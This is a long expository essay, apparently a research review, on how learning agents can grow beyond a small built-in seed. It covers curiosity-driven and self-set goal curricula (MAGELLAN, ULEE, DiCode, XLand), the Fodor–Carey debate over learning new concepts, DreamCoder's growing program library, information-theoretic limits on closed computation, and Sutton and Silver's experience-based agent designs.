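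This is good evidence that learning progress can organise a robot's practice into stages, but the designers strongly influenced what the stages were. Looking uses two settings, biting uses three because the robot bites in the direction it faces, and bashing uses four, and the skills usually appeared in that order. The designers also stuck black-and-white tags on the toys to make them easy to recognise. The robot waited for the toys to come to rest before it acted again, so it never had to learn a skill that takes several steps.

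Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan argue that curiosity alone is not enough in the real world, where some things cannot be learned, the space of possible movements is enormous, and there is no limit to what a robot could try. They would combine it with ready-made movements, suitable ways of representing tasks, a body whose abilities mature gradually, and guidance from people. That seems right, but most of these additions would make the seed bigger.

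### Learners that set their own goals

A learner can also measure progress in what it can do, as well as in what it can predict. Researchers call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and practises them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define its learning progress on a goal g as

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

where P_t(g) is the agent's chance of achieving g after t episodes of training. The agent can't know its future success rate, so in practice it uses P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g), its improvement over the last k episodes.

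Many methods choose goals by difficulty rather than by progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes several. GoalGAN, from 2018, trains a neural network to propose goals that are neither too easy nor too hard, within a range that people fix beforehand. In asymmetric self-play, from 2017, one policy, Alice, acts in the environment, and another, Bob, has to repeat or undo what Alice did. Alice's actions show that the task is possible.

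Agents that choose what to practise by tracking their progress can't keep retesting themselves on every goal when there are many. Gaven and colleagues worked with 25,000 goals in Little-Zoo, a small text-based game in which an agent picks up objects, grows plants and raises animals. About 80% of the goals are impossible because the scene lacks something they require, and only about 25 involve raising a carnivore, which takes several earlier steps. An agent that spread 500,000 practice episodes evenly across the goals would use about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and about 500 on raising carnivores.

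MAGELLAN learns to estimate the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal. It trains a separate version of the agent's pretrained language model, Flan-T5, which has 248 million parameters. Since similar goals have similar internal representations, success with one plant also raises the estimates for others. The agent chooses goals in proportion to the absolute change in their estimated success, so it also returns to goals it has begun to forget. At least a fifth of its choices stay random.

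Among the methods that were not given expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category over eight runs of 500,000 episodes each. A method that was given such groups, with all the impossible goals in one group, learned faster. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of the agent's success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked every goal separately and 0.09 for the method with expert groups.

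This system started with a pretrained language model, but much of its knowledge of which goals belong together must have come from playing the game. Gaven and colleagues found no clear grouping of the goals in the language model before training on the game, and results were poor when they kept the model frozen.

Pappalardo's system, ULEE, uses no language model. It practises in small grid worlds with objects, rules for combining them, and no outside reward. Before each practice session, a goal-search policy explores the world looking for states that the main agent would find hard to reach. A second network predicts how hard they are, and ULEE picks a goal at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. The main agent then gets many episodes to work on it. The difficulty of a goal is

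d(g) = 1 − (success rate over the last K episodes)

The earlier episodes don't count towards a goal's difficulty. If an agent fails ten times and then succeeds in eight of the last ten episodes, the goal has a difficulty of 0.2. This suits a learner that should get better at learning, since early failure doesn't make a goal too hard.

Pappalardo tested the agent on tasks it had not practised. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent acting at random or one pretrained with DIAYN, an earlier method that learns a varied set of skills without reward. Its average score rose by up to three times over 30 episodes of practice on a task. However, it scored zero on 60% of the tasks in two of the three test sets.

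The skills an agent learns in ULEE also depend heavily on how people define a goal, even though nobody tells the agent which goals to pursue. In the main version, a goal is a count of each kind of object in the grid. In another, it is an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. On a task that requires unlocking a door and picking something up, the agent averaged 0.68 after practising with object counts, but 0.00 after practising with exact arrangements. On a task that only requires reaching a place in a large empty room, it scored 0.23 with counts and 0.53 with arrangements.

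A learner that chooses tasks by progress or difficulty may practise skills that nobody wants. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) uses language models to turn a person's wishes into drives for a robot that otherwise finds its own goals and skills. One model asks the user questions until the request is clear, a second divides it into desired end states, and a third writes a formula for each state. The formula gives zero when the robot has reached the state and rises as the robot gets further away. In simulation and on a physical robot, this method produced valid drives for simple requests such as sorting apples by colour. It is a sensible way to direct curiosity towards useful skills, but a mistake in a formula would give the robot the wrong goal.

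### Where new tasks come from

A learner in a limited environment will eventually run out of new things to practise, even if it chooses perfectly. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* defines an open-ended world as one that stays both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing static isn't novel in this sense, because once an observer has learned how the dots are distributed, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

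POET, from 2019, makes new tasks by changing old ones. It keeps a population of pairs, each with a terrain and an agent learning to cross it. When an agent does well, POET makes altered copies of its terrain, perhaps with a wider gap or a higher stump, and discards those that are too easy or too hard. It also tries agents on each other's terrains, since what an agent learns on one terrain can help it cross another. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, write the basic loop as πᵢ₊₁ = train(πᵢ, E_new), where πᵢ is the current policy and E_new is a mutated version of an environment in which agents have succeeded.

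XLand, from 2021, creates tasks by combining a 3D world with a game to play in it. With 1,000 layouts, 1,000 goals and 1,000 sets of rules, for example, a generator could produce a billion tasks. XLand's successor, XLand2, has 25 billion possible variants. An agent called AdA trained on them in 2023, with a curriculum that favoured the tasks it could learn the most from. As training progressed, AdA could handle more and more tasks it had never practised, some immediately and others after a few attempts.

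A language model can write tasks that don't come from a fixed list of parts. In Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Qwen3-235B writes practice levels for Craftax, a survival game with a long sequence of tools to make and enemies to fight. Their method, DiCode, gives the language model a description of an earlier level and the agent's recent success rates. The model then writes a program for a new level, which can change the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. An early level might give the agent most of what it needs to make iron armour, and a later one would remove that help. The agent learns from scratch by reinforcement learning.

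After two billion steps, the agent's average score on 1,024 new Craftax worlds was 48.55, 17% higher than the 41.59 scored by the best alternative, the same kind of agent without a curriculum. It made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no other agent did in any game. Older curriculum methods, which could choose only between different layouts of the normal game, did no better than practice without a curriculum.

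Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the earlier level | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| New goals only, with normal worlds and rules | 42.82 |
| No earlier level and no information about the agent | 41.12 |
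| No curriculum | 41.59 |

A language model that had information about the game but not about the agent therefore did not help. A better language model did help once it had this feedback. The comparison gives every agent the same number of steps in the game but does not count the computation used to run a very large language model to write the levels.

DiCode scores each level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and uses the score to choose which levels to build on and which to repeat. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always wins or always loses. This creates a version of the noisy television problem. If a level depends on a coin flip, the agent will keep winning half the time, and the level will keep the highest possible score of 0.25. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding learning progress, which would be zero for the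 coin flip. They also cite the agent's success rate on its practice levels, which stayed near 0.5 throughout, as evidence that the difficulty kept pace with the agent. Coin-flip levels would produce the same figure, so the agent's higher scores in the normal game are much better evidence.

### How open-ended these systems are

People still decide a lot about what can happen in all of these worlds.

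| System | Learned from scratch | Borrowed from a language model | Fixed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN (Gaven and colleagues) | A small network that turns the language model's output into an estimate of success | Flan-T5, trained further to act and to judge goals | Little-Zoo's objects, rules and possible goals |
| ULEE (Pappalardo) | The agent, the goal search and the difficulty predictor | Nothing | The grid worlds and the format of a goal |
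| DiCode (Mitsides and colleagues) | The agent | Qwen3-235B, which writes the levels | The Craftax game engine, the first levels and the instructions to the language model |

DiCode has the most freedom, since its levels are programs. But they all run on the Craftax engine, and Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the language model can invent. It can make gnomes stronger or put a furnace beside the agent, but it can't add physics that the engine doesn't have. Removing the engine would lift this limit, but the language model could then invent worlds that don't work.

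A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee lasting novelty. Most of the 25 billion variants in XLand2 must resemble many others, and an agent that has learned the rules for combining objects will encounter little that is new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* assesses novelty from the viewpoint of a person trying to predict the abilities of successive versions of AdA. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so the paper calls AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month.

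The paper attributes the levelling off to limits in both the task space and the size of AdA's neural network, so a better task generator alone might not be enough. It makes a similar point about a person who reads ever more difficult Wikipedia articles. Once the reader starts to forget earlier articles, a longer history no longer helps them with the next one, and the series stops being learnable for them. An unchanged world can therefore stop being open-ended because of the learner's limited memory.

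No experiment could confirm unlimited open-endedness, because the novelty would have to continue forever. The definition also requires every extra observation to improve predictions of every later product, which probably no real system achieves. A more useful question is how long a system keeps producing things that are new and learnable, and for which observers.

Momennejad and Raileanu object that systems such as POET and XLand usually handle variation within one environment or one family of games, and that their agents reuse whole skills in similar situations instead of recombining their parts. An agent that has learned to open a door with a key might then be no better at opening a crate with a lever. They propose training systems to predict which reusable operation comes next, but they support this proposal with case studies rather than a working system.

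Most of the experiments test a narrow range of tasks. DiCode's 1,024 test worlds all come from Craftax, and AdA's unfamiliar tasks all come from XLand2. ULEE's transfer test was broader. After practising in grids with four rooms, the agent tried a set of older grid-world tasks with different layouts. With 20 episodes to adapt, it scored 0.75 at unlocking a door, where random actions scored 0.03. It scored 0.01 in a puzzle with a locked room, and in a large empty room with a random starting point it did about as well as chance (0.17 against 0.15). So some skills carried over to a new task and layout, but the agent still had the same kind of observations and the same movements. Both would change for a robot going from a simulator to a real workshop.

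## How a learner can acquire concepts its seed lacks

A learner can choose its tasks well and still lack the terms to describe what they have in common. AERA could relate quantities only through linear formulas, so it could never have learned from practice alone how a lamp swings on its cord. Drescher's program could at least create synthetic items to represent hidden conditions that no sensor detected. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether a learner can acquire a concept that its starting language can't express.

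### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a learner can't acquire concepts it couldn't already express. Suppose the workshop robot's owner calls some boxes "shovable". According to Fodor, the robot can learn what the word means only by forming a hypothesis, such as "a box is shovable if it is light and not bolted down", and checking it against the boxes it has heard the owner describe. But to form this hypothesis, the robot must already be able to represent "light", "bolted down", "and" and "not". It learns only that the word "shovable" goes with a combination of concepts it could already express.

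The expressive power of a language is the range of things someone could define in it. If all learning consists of testing hypotheses, experience can show a learner which definitions are useful but can't extend that range.

Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts have no definition. An animal can be a dog without barking or having a tail, and other attempts to define "dog" in simpler terms fail in the same way. Without a definition, a child could learn the concept only by testing the hypothesis that "dog" means dog, which requires already having the concept. Fodor concluded that people are born with nearly all the concepts that simple words express, and later applied the argument to every concept, with or without a definition. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* quotes Fodor as writing in 2008, "The very idea of concept learning is, I think, confused."

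If Fodor is right that concepts without definitions, such as "dog", must be innate, nobody can build a general learner from a small seed, because the designers would have to write in every such concept. If he is right only that learning cannot increase a learner's expressive power, the seed needs a language that can express whatever the learner will later need, and such a language might be quite small.

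Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard University, replies in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014). She agrees that most concepts behind simple words have no definition, but denies that people are born with all of them (the *Oxford English Dictionary* has more than 500,000 such words). She also denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. For example, an animal that becomes sick some time after eating a new food avoids that food from then on, without weighing one hypothesis against another.

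This is a good counterexample to Fodor's premise about learning, but it is weak evidence that a learner can gain a new concept, because the animal attaches a new response to a food it could already recognise. Carey's stronger cases are concepts that people acquire slowly and with difficulty, including the whole numbers.

### How children learn what number words mean

Young children learn to recite "one, two, three" up to six or higher before they know what the words mean. They then learn the meanings one at a time. A child at the "two-knower" stage will hand over one or two toys when asked, but grabs a handful when asked for three or five. Children spend roughly a year learning the first three or four words. Then, at about three and a half, they work out the rest of the list all at once.

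Carey (2004) proposes that children make this jump by bootstrapping, in a narrower sense than the one used so far. The child starts with mental models of small collections, {X} for "one" and {X, X} for "two", which it can match against real objects. It also has the memorised list of number words. The child knows their order but, beyond the first few, not their exact meanings. The models and the list have little to do with each other at first. The child then notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the collection, and infers a general rule: if a number word refers to collections of n objects, the next word refers to collections of n + 1. This rule gives "seven" a meaning that neither the models nor the list could have given it alone.

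Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that this account assumes what it should explain. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and understand the first three. Both draw Carey's conclusion. Fran then learns the usual way to continue the list, while a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to say "none" after "nine" and start again from "one". Jan says "none" for ten cookies, and "one" for eleven cookies or for twenty-one.

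Jan follows Carey's rule correctly, since every extra cookie moves her one word along. Yet she hasn't learned the natural numbers, which never end or circle back. The rule leads a child to them only if her list of number words continues in the right way, and Rips and colleagues say that knowing how to continue it already amounts to knowing the structure of the numbers. When the twins draw their conclusion, neither has met either way of continuing the list, so they aren't choosing between two hypotheses. Rips and colleagues therefore don't regard this as the familiar problem that any data fit many generalisations.

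The objection works against the claim that Carey's rule supplies the whole concept of natural number. It is weaker against the claim that children learn something new, because a child who can recite as far as "nine" gains exact meanings for "four" to "nine". In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, a reply to later work by the group, Carey (2008) makes the related complaint that they misunderstand what counts as a precursor of a concept.

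### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned the dispute into a computer model. Each hypothesis is a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The learner can build these programs from the following operations.

| Kind | Operations |
|---|---|
| Small sets | Test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members |
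| Sets in general | Union, intersection, removing one set from another, selecting one member |
| Logic | And, or, not, if |
| Count list | Next word, previous word, whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Apply the whole current program to a set |

No operation adds one to a number, and none starts the count again after some limit. A two-knower's program returns "one" for a set with one member, "two" for a set with two, and no answer for anything else. The program for counting is about as short:

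*If the set has one member, return "one". Otherwise remove one member, apply this program to what is left, and return the next word.*

Given three ducks, the program removes one, then another, which leaves a single duck, for which it returns "one". It then moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, first to "two" and then to "three". The same few operations work for a set of any size that the list covers.

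The learner chooses between programs by Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The prior, P(program), favours short programs that reuse their parts, with an extra penalty γ for recursion. The other factor depends on how well the program predicts the words the learner hears. If speakers are reliable with probability α and the list has N words, the word heard has probability α + (1 − α)/N when the program predicts it, (1 − α)/N when the program predicts a different word, and 1/N when the program gives no answer. A program therefore scores higher on this factor when it gives no answer than when it gives a wrong one.

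In the main example, α is 0.75 and the natural logarithm of γ is −25, so recursion makes a program about 70 billion times less probable at the start. With ten words, the three probabilities are 0.775, 0.025 and 0.1. Each time the learner hears "five" for five objects, the counting program becomes 7.75 times more probable relative to a three-knower's program, which has no answer for sets of four or more. Each time the learner hears a wrong word for a set that large, the counting program becomes 4 times less probable relative to the three-knower's. On average, about 20 observations of such sets cancel the penalty, if the programs are otherwise equally probable.

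Piantadosi and colleagues generated the observations using the frequencies of number words in speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. Small numbers are much more common, so simple programs explain most of the data at first. The model learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then switched to counting. By 200 observations, the counting program was the most probable.

The order of the stages is a real result, because the model could have settled on thousands of stranger programs. The order also holds over a wide range of penalties. The timing is much less informative, because it depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the model starts counting almost as soon as it has learned "one", and with a very large penalty it stays a four-knower for a long time. The designers also gave the model ready-made tests for sets of one, two and three members. Their informal trials suggest that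 it would count earlier without the tests for two and three.

To answer Rips and colleagues, they gave the same model data from a circular system, in which six objects are "one" and seven are "two". The model learned this system, but the program for it is so complex that the search needed extra help to find it. With ordinary data, the model rejected circular systems, which need longer programs and give wrong answers for larger sets. The seed therefore allows Jan's way of counting, and the model rules it out based on the data.

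This answers the charge of circularity well but incompletely. The model starts with the count list and an operation for finding the next word, and it doesn't learn that the list never loops back to an earlier word. Rips and colleagues said Carey had taken something close to this knowledge for granted. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that a learner could fill it by a similar inference, since after fifty new words in a row, the next will probably be new too.

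Their explanation also differs from Carey's. In the model, a learner who heard only the first three number words would never begin to count, because a three-knower's program would explain everything the learner heard. If children instead start counting by noticing an analogy, as Carey proposes, they might do so without hearing larger numbers. Psychologists can't ethically hide larger numbers from children, but they could give some three-knowers extra practice with those numbers and see whether they start counting sooner than other children.

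### What makes a concept new

The counting program is new to the learner because none of its earlier programs used the count list this way. But the learner's language could express this program from the start, so the language's expressive power has not grown. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this and regard new concepts as new combinations of operations the learner already had.

They have a better reply to Fodor's claim about concepts without definitions. If thinking is a kind of computation, then some program captures whatever people do when they recognise a banana or a bureaucrat, even if no short English phrase does. A language needs only a few simple operations to express any program, a property called Turing-completeness. (The language in the number model isn't Turing-complete, but a small change would make it so.) The seed can therefore be tiny and still have all the expressive power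 it will ever need, provided that its sensors supply the right inputs. Fodor's conclusion about expressive power may be true, but the builder of a seed can easily meet the requirement it sets.

The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing concepts a person "possesses", which they could come to use, from "manifest" concepts, which they can think with now. On this view, bootstrapping only makes manifest the concepts the learner already possessed. Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty, because nobody denies that people were always capable of acquiring the concepts they end up with. Carey's reply seems right, at least for anyone building a learner, because a robot can't plan with a program it has never found.

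Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, finds another weakness. Fodor assumes that anyone who does something has the ability to do it, but a poor archer can hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a learner that assembles hypotheses at random can hit on one containing a concept it could not have called up at will. It can then test the hypothesis before it has the concept, so the learning is not circular. The search in the number model works roughly this way, by randomly changing pieces of a program. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) also uses computer science and information theory to argue that people do learn new concepts in an important sense.

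### DreamCoder's growing library

Being able to express a program is of little use if the learner would need longer than the age of the universe to find it. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that makes useful programs easier to find by adding to its own language. Each task consists of a few examples, such as some lists of numbers and their sorted versions, and a solution is a program that reproduces them. The system repeats three phases:

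1. While awake, it tries to solve tasks by testing programs, starting with those that a neural network rates as most promising. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.
2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for parts that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to a library. It can then use each of them as a single operation.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network to look at a task and predict which operations will solve it. Half of the training problems are tasks it solved while awake. It makes up the other half by assembling random programs from its library, and then solves them.

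DreamCoder needs the invented problems because it typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train the network. As the library improves, the invented problems become more varied and more like real tasks.

An exact criterion determines what goes into the library. DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

length of the library + total length of the solutions rewritten with that library

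If six solutions contain the same fragment of ten operations, writing it out each time takes 60 operations. Storing it in the library takes ten, plus one in each solution to call it, or 16 in all. If only one solution contained it, storing it would raise the total from ten to 11, so DreamCoder would leave it out.

Solutions often share a part without looking alike. For example, one program might double every number in a list, while another subtracts 1 from every number. To find the common part, DreamCoder rewrites both programs in equivalent forms. This pair has about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites, which DreamCoder represents compactly in a data structure with a million nodes. The common part is "map", a standard operation that applies any given function to each element of a list.

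New entries can use old ones, so the library grows in layers. While practising 109 list tasks, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest element, and then used that function to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The solution makes five calls to library functions, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the starting operations needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

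The reduction is so large because search time grows roughly as breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. With ten choices per step, there are 10³² programs of 32 steps. Twenty new library functions would raise the choices to 30, but if they shortened the program to five steps, there would be only about 24 million candidates (30⁵). The neural network reduces the search further by ruling out unpromising choices.

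Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each. After learning, it solved 79.6%, though it had not practised any of them. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions without the library or without the network. The full system solved nearly all new tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, while neither these versions nor any other method tested solved more than 60%. This is strong evidence that the new concepts themselves make later learning possible.

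### Starting from the Lisp of 1959

In most of these experiments, DreamCoder began with map and other useful list operations. Ellis and colleagues then removed them and left only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, an early programming language. These included taking the first element of a list, taking the rest of it, and adding an element to the front. DreamCoder also had a general operation for recursion. They gave it 20 exercises of the kind beginners do in computer science classes.

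DreamCoder solved all 20, and its library grew to include many of the functions programmers now use to work with lists. It first found "fold", which combines the elements of a list into a result, such as their sum. It then found "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value, as in counting from 1 to 10. It used these to build other functions, including map and one that measures the length of a list. Computer scientists had already shown that fold and unfold are the most basic operations of this type.

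The run took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly 7,700 processor-hours, which is more than 380 for each beginner's exercise. Despite this heavy computation, the experiment shows that a system can build a good set of concepts from a very small one. It is weaker evidence that the system would find such concepts in an ordinary environment, because people chose the exercises, and exercises that all involve working through lists strongly favor learning fold.

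In another experiment with a similar limitation, DreamCoder started with map, fold and arithmetic and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Along the way, it invented the basic operations of vector algebra and a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which covers both gravity and electric force. But the examples were numbers that fitted each equation, with the relevant quantities already picked out, so DreamCoder didn't have to discover which properties matter, such as mass rather than colour.

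### How much a closed program can add to its seed

DreamCoder trains on problems it invents, which seems to give it knowledge from nowhere. Information theory sets a strict limit on this. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard result for any computable function f, where c is a constant:

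K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Let x be a seed and let f be the instruction "run this for t steps". Describing f takes little more than writing down t, which needs about log₂ t binary digits. If s₀ is the seed and sₜ is the state of the program after t steps, then

K(sₜ) ≤ K(s₀) + log₂ t + small terms

This applies to a closed, deterministic program, one that receives no sensor readings, no messages and no random numbers from outside. For 10¹⁸ steps,

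log₂ 10¹⁸ = 18 × log₂ 10 ≈ 18 × 3.32 ≈ 60 bits

The small terms are a constant and perhaps a dozen bits to mark where the number ends. At a billion steps a second, the program would run for about 32 years. By then it might have filled terabytes of memory, but leaving aside the small terms, the shortest description of its state would be only about 60 bits longer than that of its seed, less than the 64 bits usually used to store an eight-letter word.

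Yampolskiy reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney that when a program rewrites itself, the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n, where n counts rewrites, not steps. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That does not follow, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time needed to compute something from its description. "The rules of chess, plus this learning method, run for a month" may completely describe a strong chess program, but it won't help a player who has ten seconds to choose a move.

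### What computation adds for a limited learner

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It ended up with megabytes of learned parameters and played better than any human. By the inequality above, it gained almost no information. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a learner with limited time, and propose another. Take all the programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

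P* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of the best program, |P*|, is the "epiplexity" of the data and measures how much structure the learner can extract. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the learner. As with DreamCoder's library, adding to the program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds.

The robot watching digits from a strong cipher sees a sequence that a short program with no time limit could reproduce from the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, under a realistic time limit, the output of a secure generator of this kind has almost the highest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity.

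Other simple rules produce a lot to learn. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later.

| Rule | What the network learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
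|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It soon predicted the simple, repeating behaviour | Low | Low |
| 30 | It made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | It kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

Three equally short descriptions therefore gave the learner very different amounts to learn. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide. A network without enough computing to work through every step can still predict well if it learns how these patterns behave. When the researchers allowed more computing, a network that worked through the steps one by one suddenly did best, and its epiplexity was much lower, probably because it had found the simple rule. Even if its seed already contains the exact rule, a learner with limited time needs a concept such as "moving pattern" that a learner with unlimited time could do without, and it can form that concept by computation alone.

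The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others with the position first. Both versions contain the same information in the classical sense. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict, but the networks extracted more structure and were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular purpose. The estimates are also rough, and the simpler of the two methods typically gives values several times higher.

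### Facts that computation can't supply

AlphaZero could learn so much without outside data because the rules of chess define its whole world, and its designers had put them in the seed. A workshop also contains facts that don't follow from any rule the designers could write down. Suppose the owners put the charging plate on one of 1,024 floor tiles, chosen at random. Specifying the tile takes only ten bits, far fewer than the 60 that a closed program could add in 10¹⁸ steps. But if the robot has no working sensors, it will go through the same states wherever the plate is, so nothing in its memory can depend on the plate's location. The extra 60 bits record how long the program has been running and contain no information about the workshop.

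Information theorists express this as the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is a fact about the world, X is the data a learner starts with, Y is anything it computes from X, and I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. If the seed contains no information about where the plate is, I(X; W) is zero, and I(Y; W) is also zero no matter how much the learner computes.

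Ten yes-or-no observations could identify the tile if each one ruled out half of the remaining tiles. Even a single on/off sensor, read once a second, can provide up to 60 bits a minute. The robot can then use what it has sensed for further computation, such as planning routes to the plate or practising them in a simulation. The owners could also write the tile's number into the seed, but someone would first have to look at the floor to find it.

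## Agents that start with only observations, actions and a reward

Richard Sutton and David Silver want an artificial agent to learn about the world entirely through its own sensors and actions. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver led the research at DeepMind behind AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero. They would give an agent a stream of observations, a set of actions, a reward and general learning methods, and leave it to discover the rest.

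The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports a talk at MIT in which Sutton described a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and whose core might fit into five pages of code. Sutton bases this partly on "the bitter lesson", the claim that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. In *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, the journalist 胡 (2026) reports a later talk in which Sutton described even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as details of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself.

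Such a seed would still contain priors, since someone has to choose the learning methods, the sensors and the reward.

### Streams of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to learn mainly from data they generate by acting. They contrast this with the language models of the time in several ways:

- The agent would live through one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It could pursue a goal for months and carry over what it learned.
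- It would act through computers, instruments and robot arms, as well as through dialogue.
- Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is only guessing at the result, but a person who eats the cake can report how it tasted.
- It would plan by predicting what its actions will do to the world, and might find ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

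Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from people 1,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, while an agent that learned 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, so an agent that only imitates human thought cannot correct the errors it inherits.

This is a good argument for letting an agent test what it believes, but a weak one for starting without human knowledge, because the physicists who replaced Newton's theory had all studied it first. Silver and Sutton's leading example, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Their essay therefore allows a pretrained start, while Sutton's own architecture does not.

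They also see that one fixed reward would make an agent hard to direct. They suggest a neural network that picks signals and combines them into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture when the user was dissatisfied. This would make a bad reward easier to correct, though each signal could still mislead the agent, as the robot's battery gauge could.

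### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent can never finish learning because the world is always far more complex than the agent. They call this the big world hypothesis. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one, an approach researchers call tracking.

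Tracking can help even if the world never changes. Suppose half the workshop floor is carpet, where rolling one metre uses 2 units of charge, and the other half is concrete, where it uses 1. The robot can store only one number to predict the charge used per metre. The best fixed number is 1.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every metre. If the robot instead moves its number halfway towards the latest reading after each metre, its errors after crossing from carpet to concrete are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, adding up to about 2. If it rolls 100 metres before crossing back, its average error is about 0.02.

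A robot with more memory could store both numbers and learn where the carpet ends, so whether a world is "big" depends on the agent. But Sutton argues that no real agent will have enough memory for everything that matters to it. A world with other people in it contains minds as complex as the agent's own, and the agent can't hold a complete model of them all.

Researchers have usually formalized this idea by limiting the agent, such as by capping how much information it can hold. *The World Is Bigger!* instead places the agent inside its environment. The environment has no size limit and can simulate any agent of limited capacity as part of its state, so it is always bigger than the agent.

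The hypothesis is plausible and gives a strong reason for agents to keep learning after release. It doesn't settle how much an agent should know at the start, since a robot with a pretrained network could also track changes. Sutton and Javed also apply it to simulators, which are much simpler than the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake". That seems too strong, because a robot can still learn to balance in a simulator that gets many things wrong.

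### How OaK would build skills and concepts

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that develops its own concepts. Its options are policies with a stopping condition, such as "roll towards the door until the bumper touches something". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes how the agent would build abstractions in five steps. In the workshop, they might go like this:

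1. The robot constructs a feature, which is a quantity that describes its situation. From its camera picture and its wheel speeds, it might construct "a box is against my front".
2. If the feature looks useful, the robot sets itself the subproblem of making it true.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. The policy steers towards the nearest box, and the option stops on contact.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how the robot's situation will have changed when the option stops and how much reward it will collect on the way.
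5. It plans by comparing sequences of options with the help of these models.

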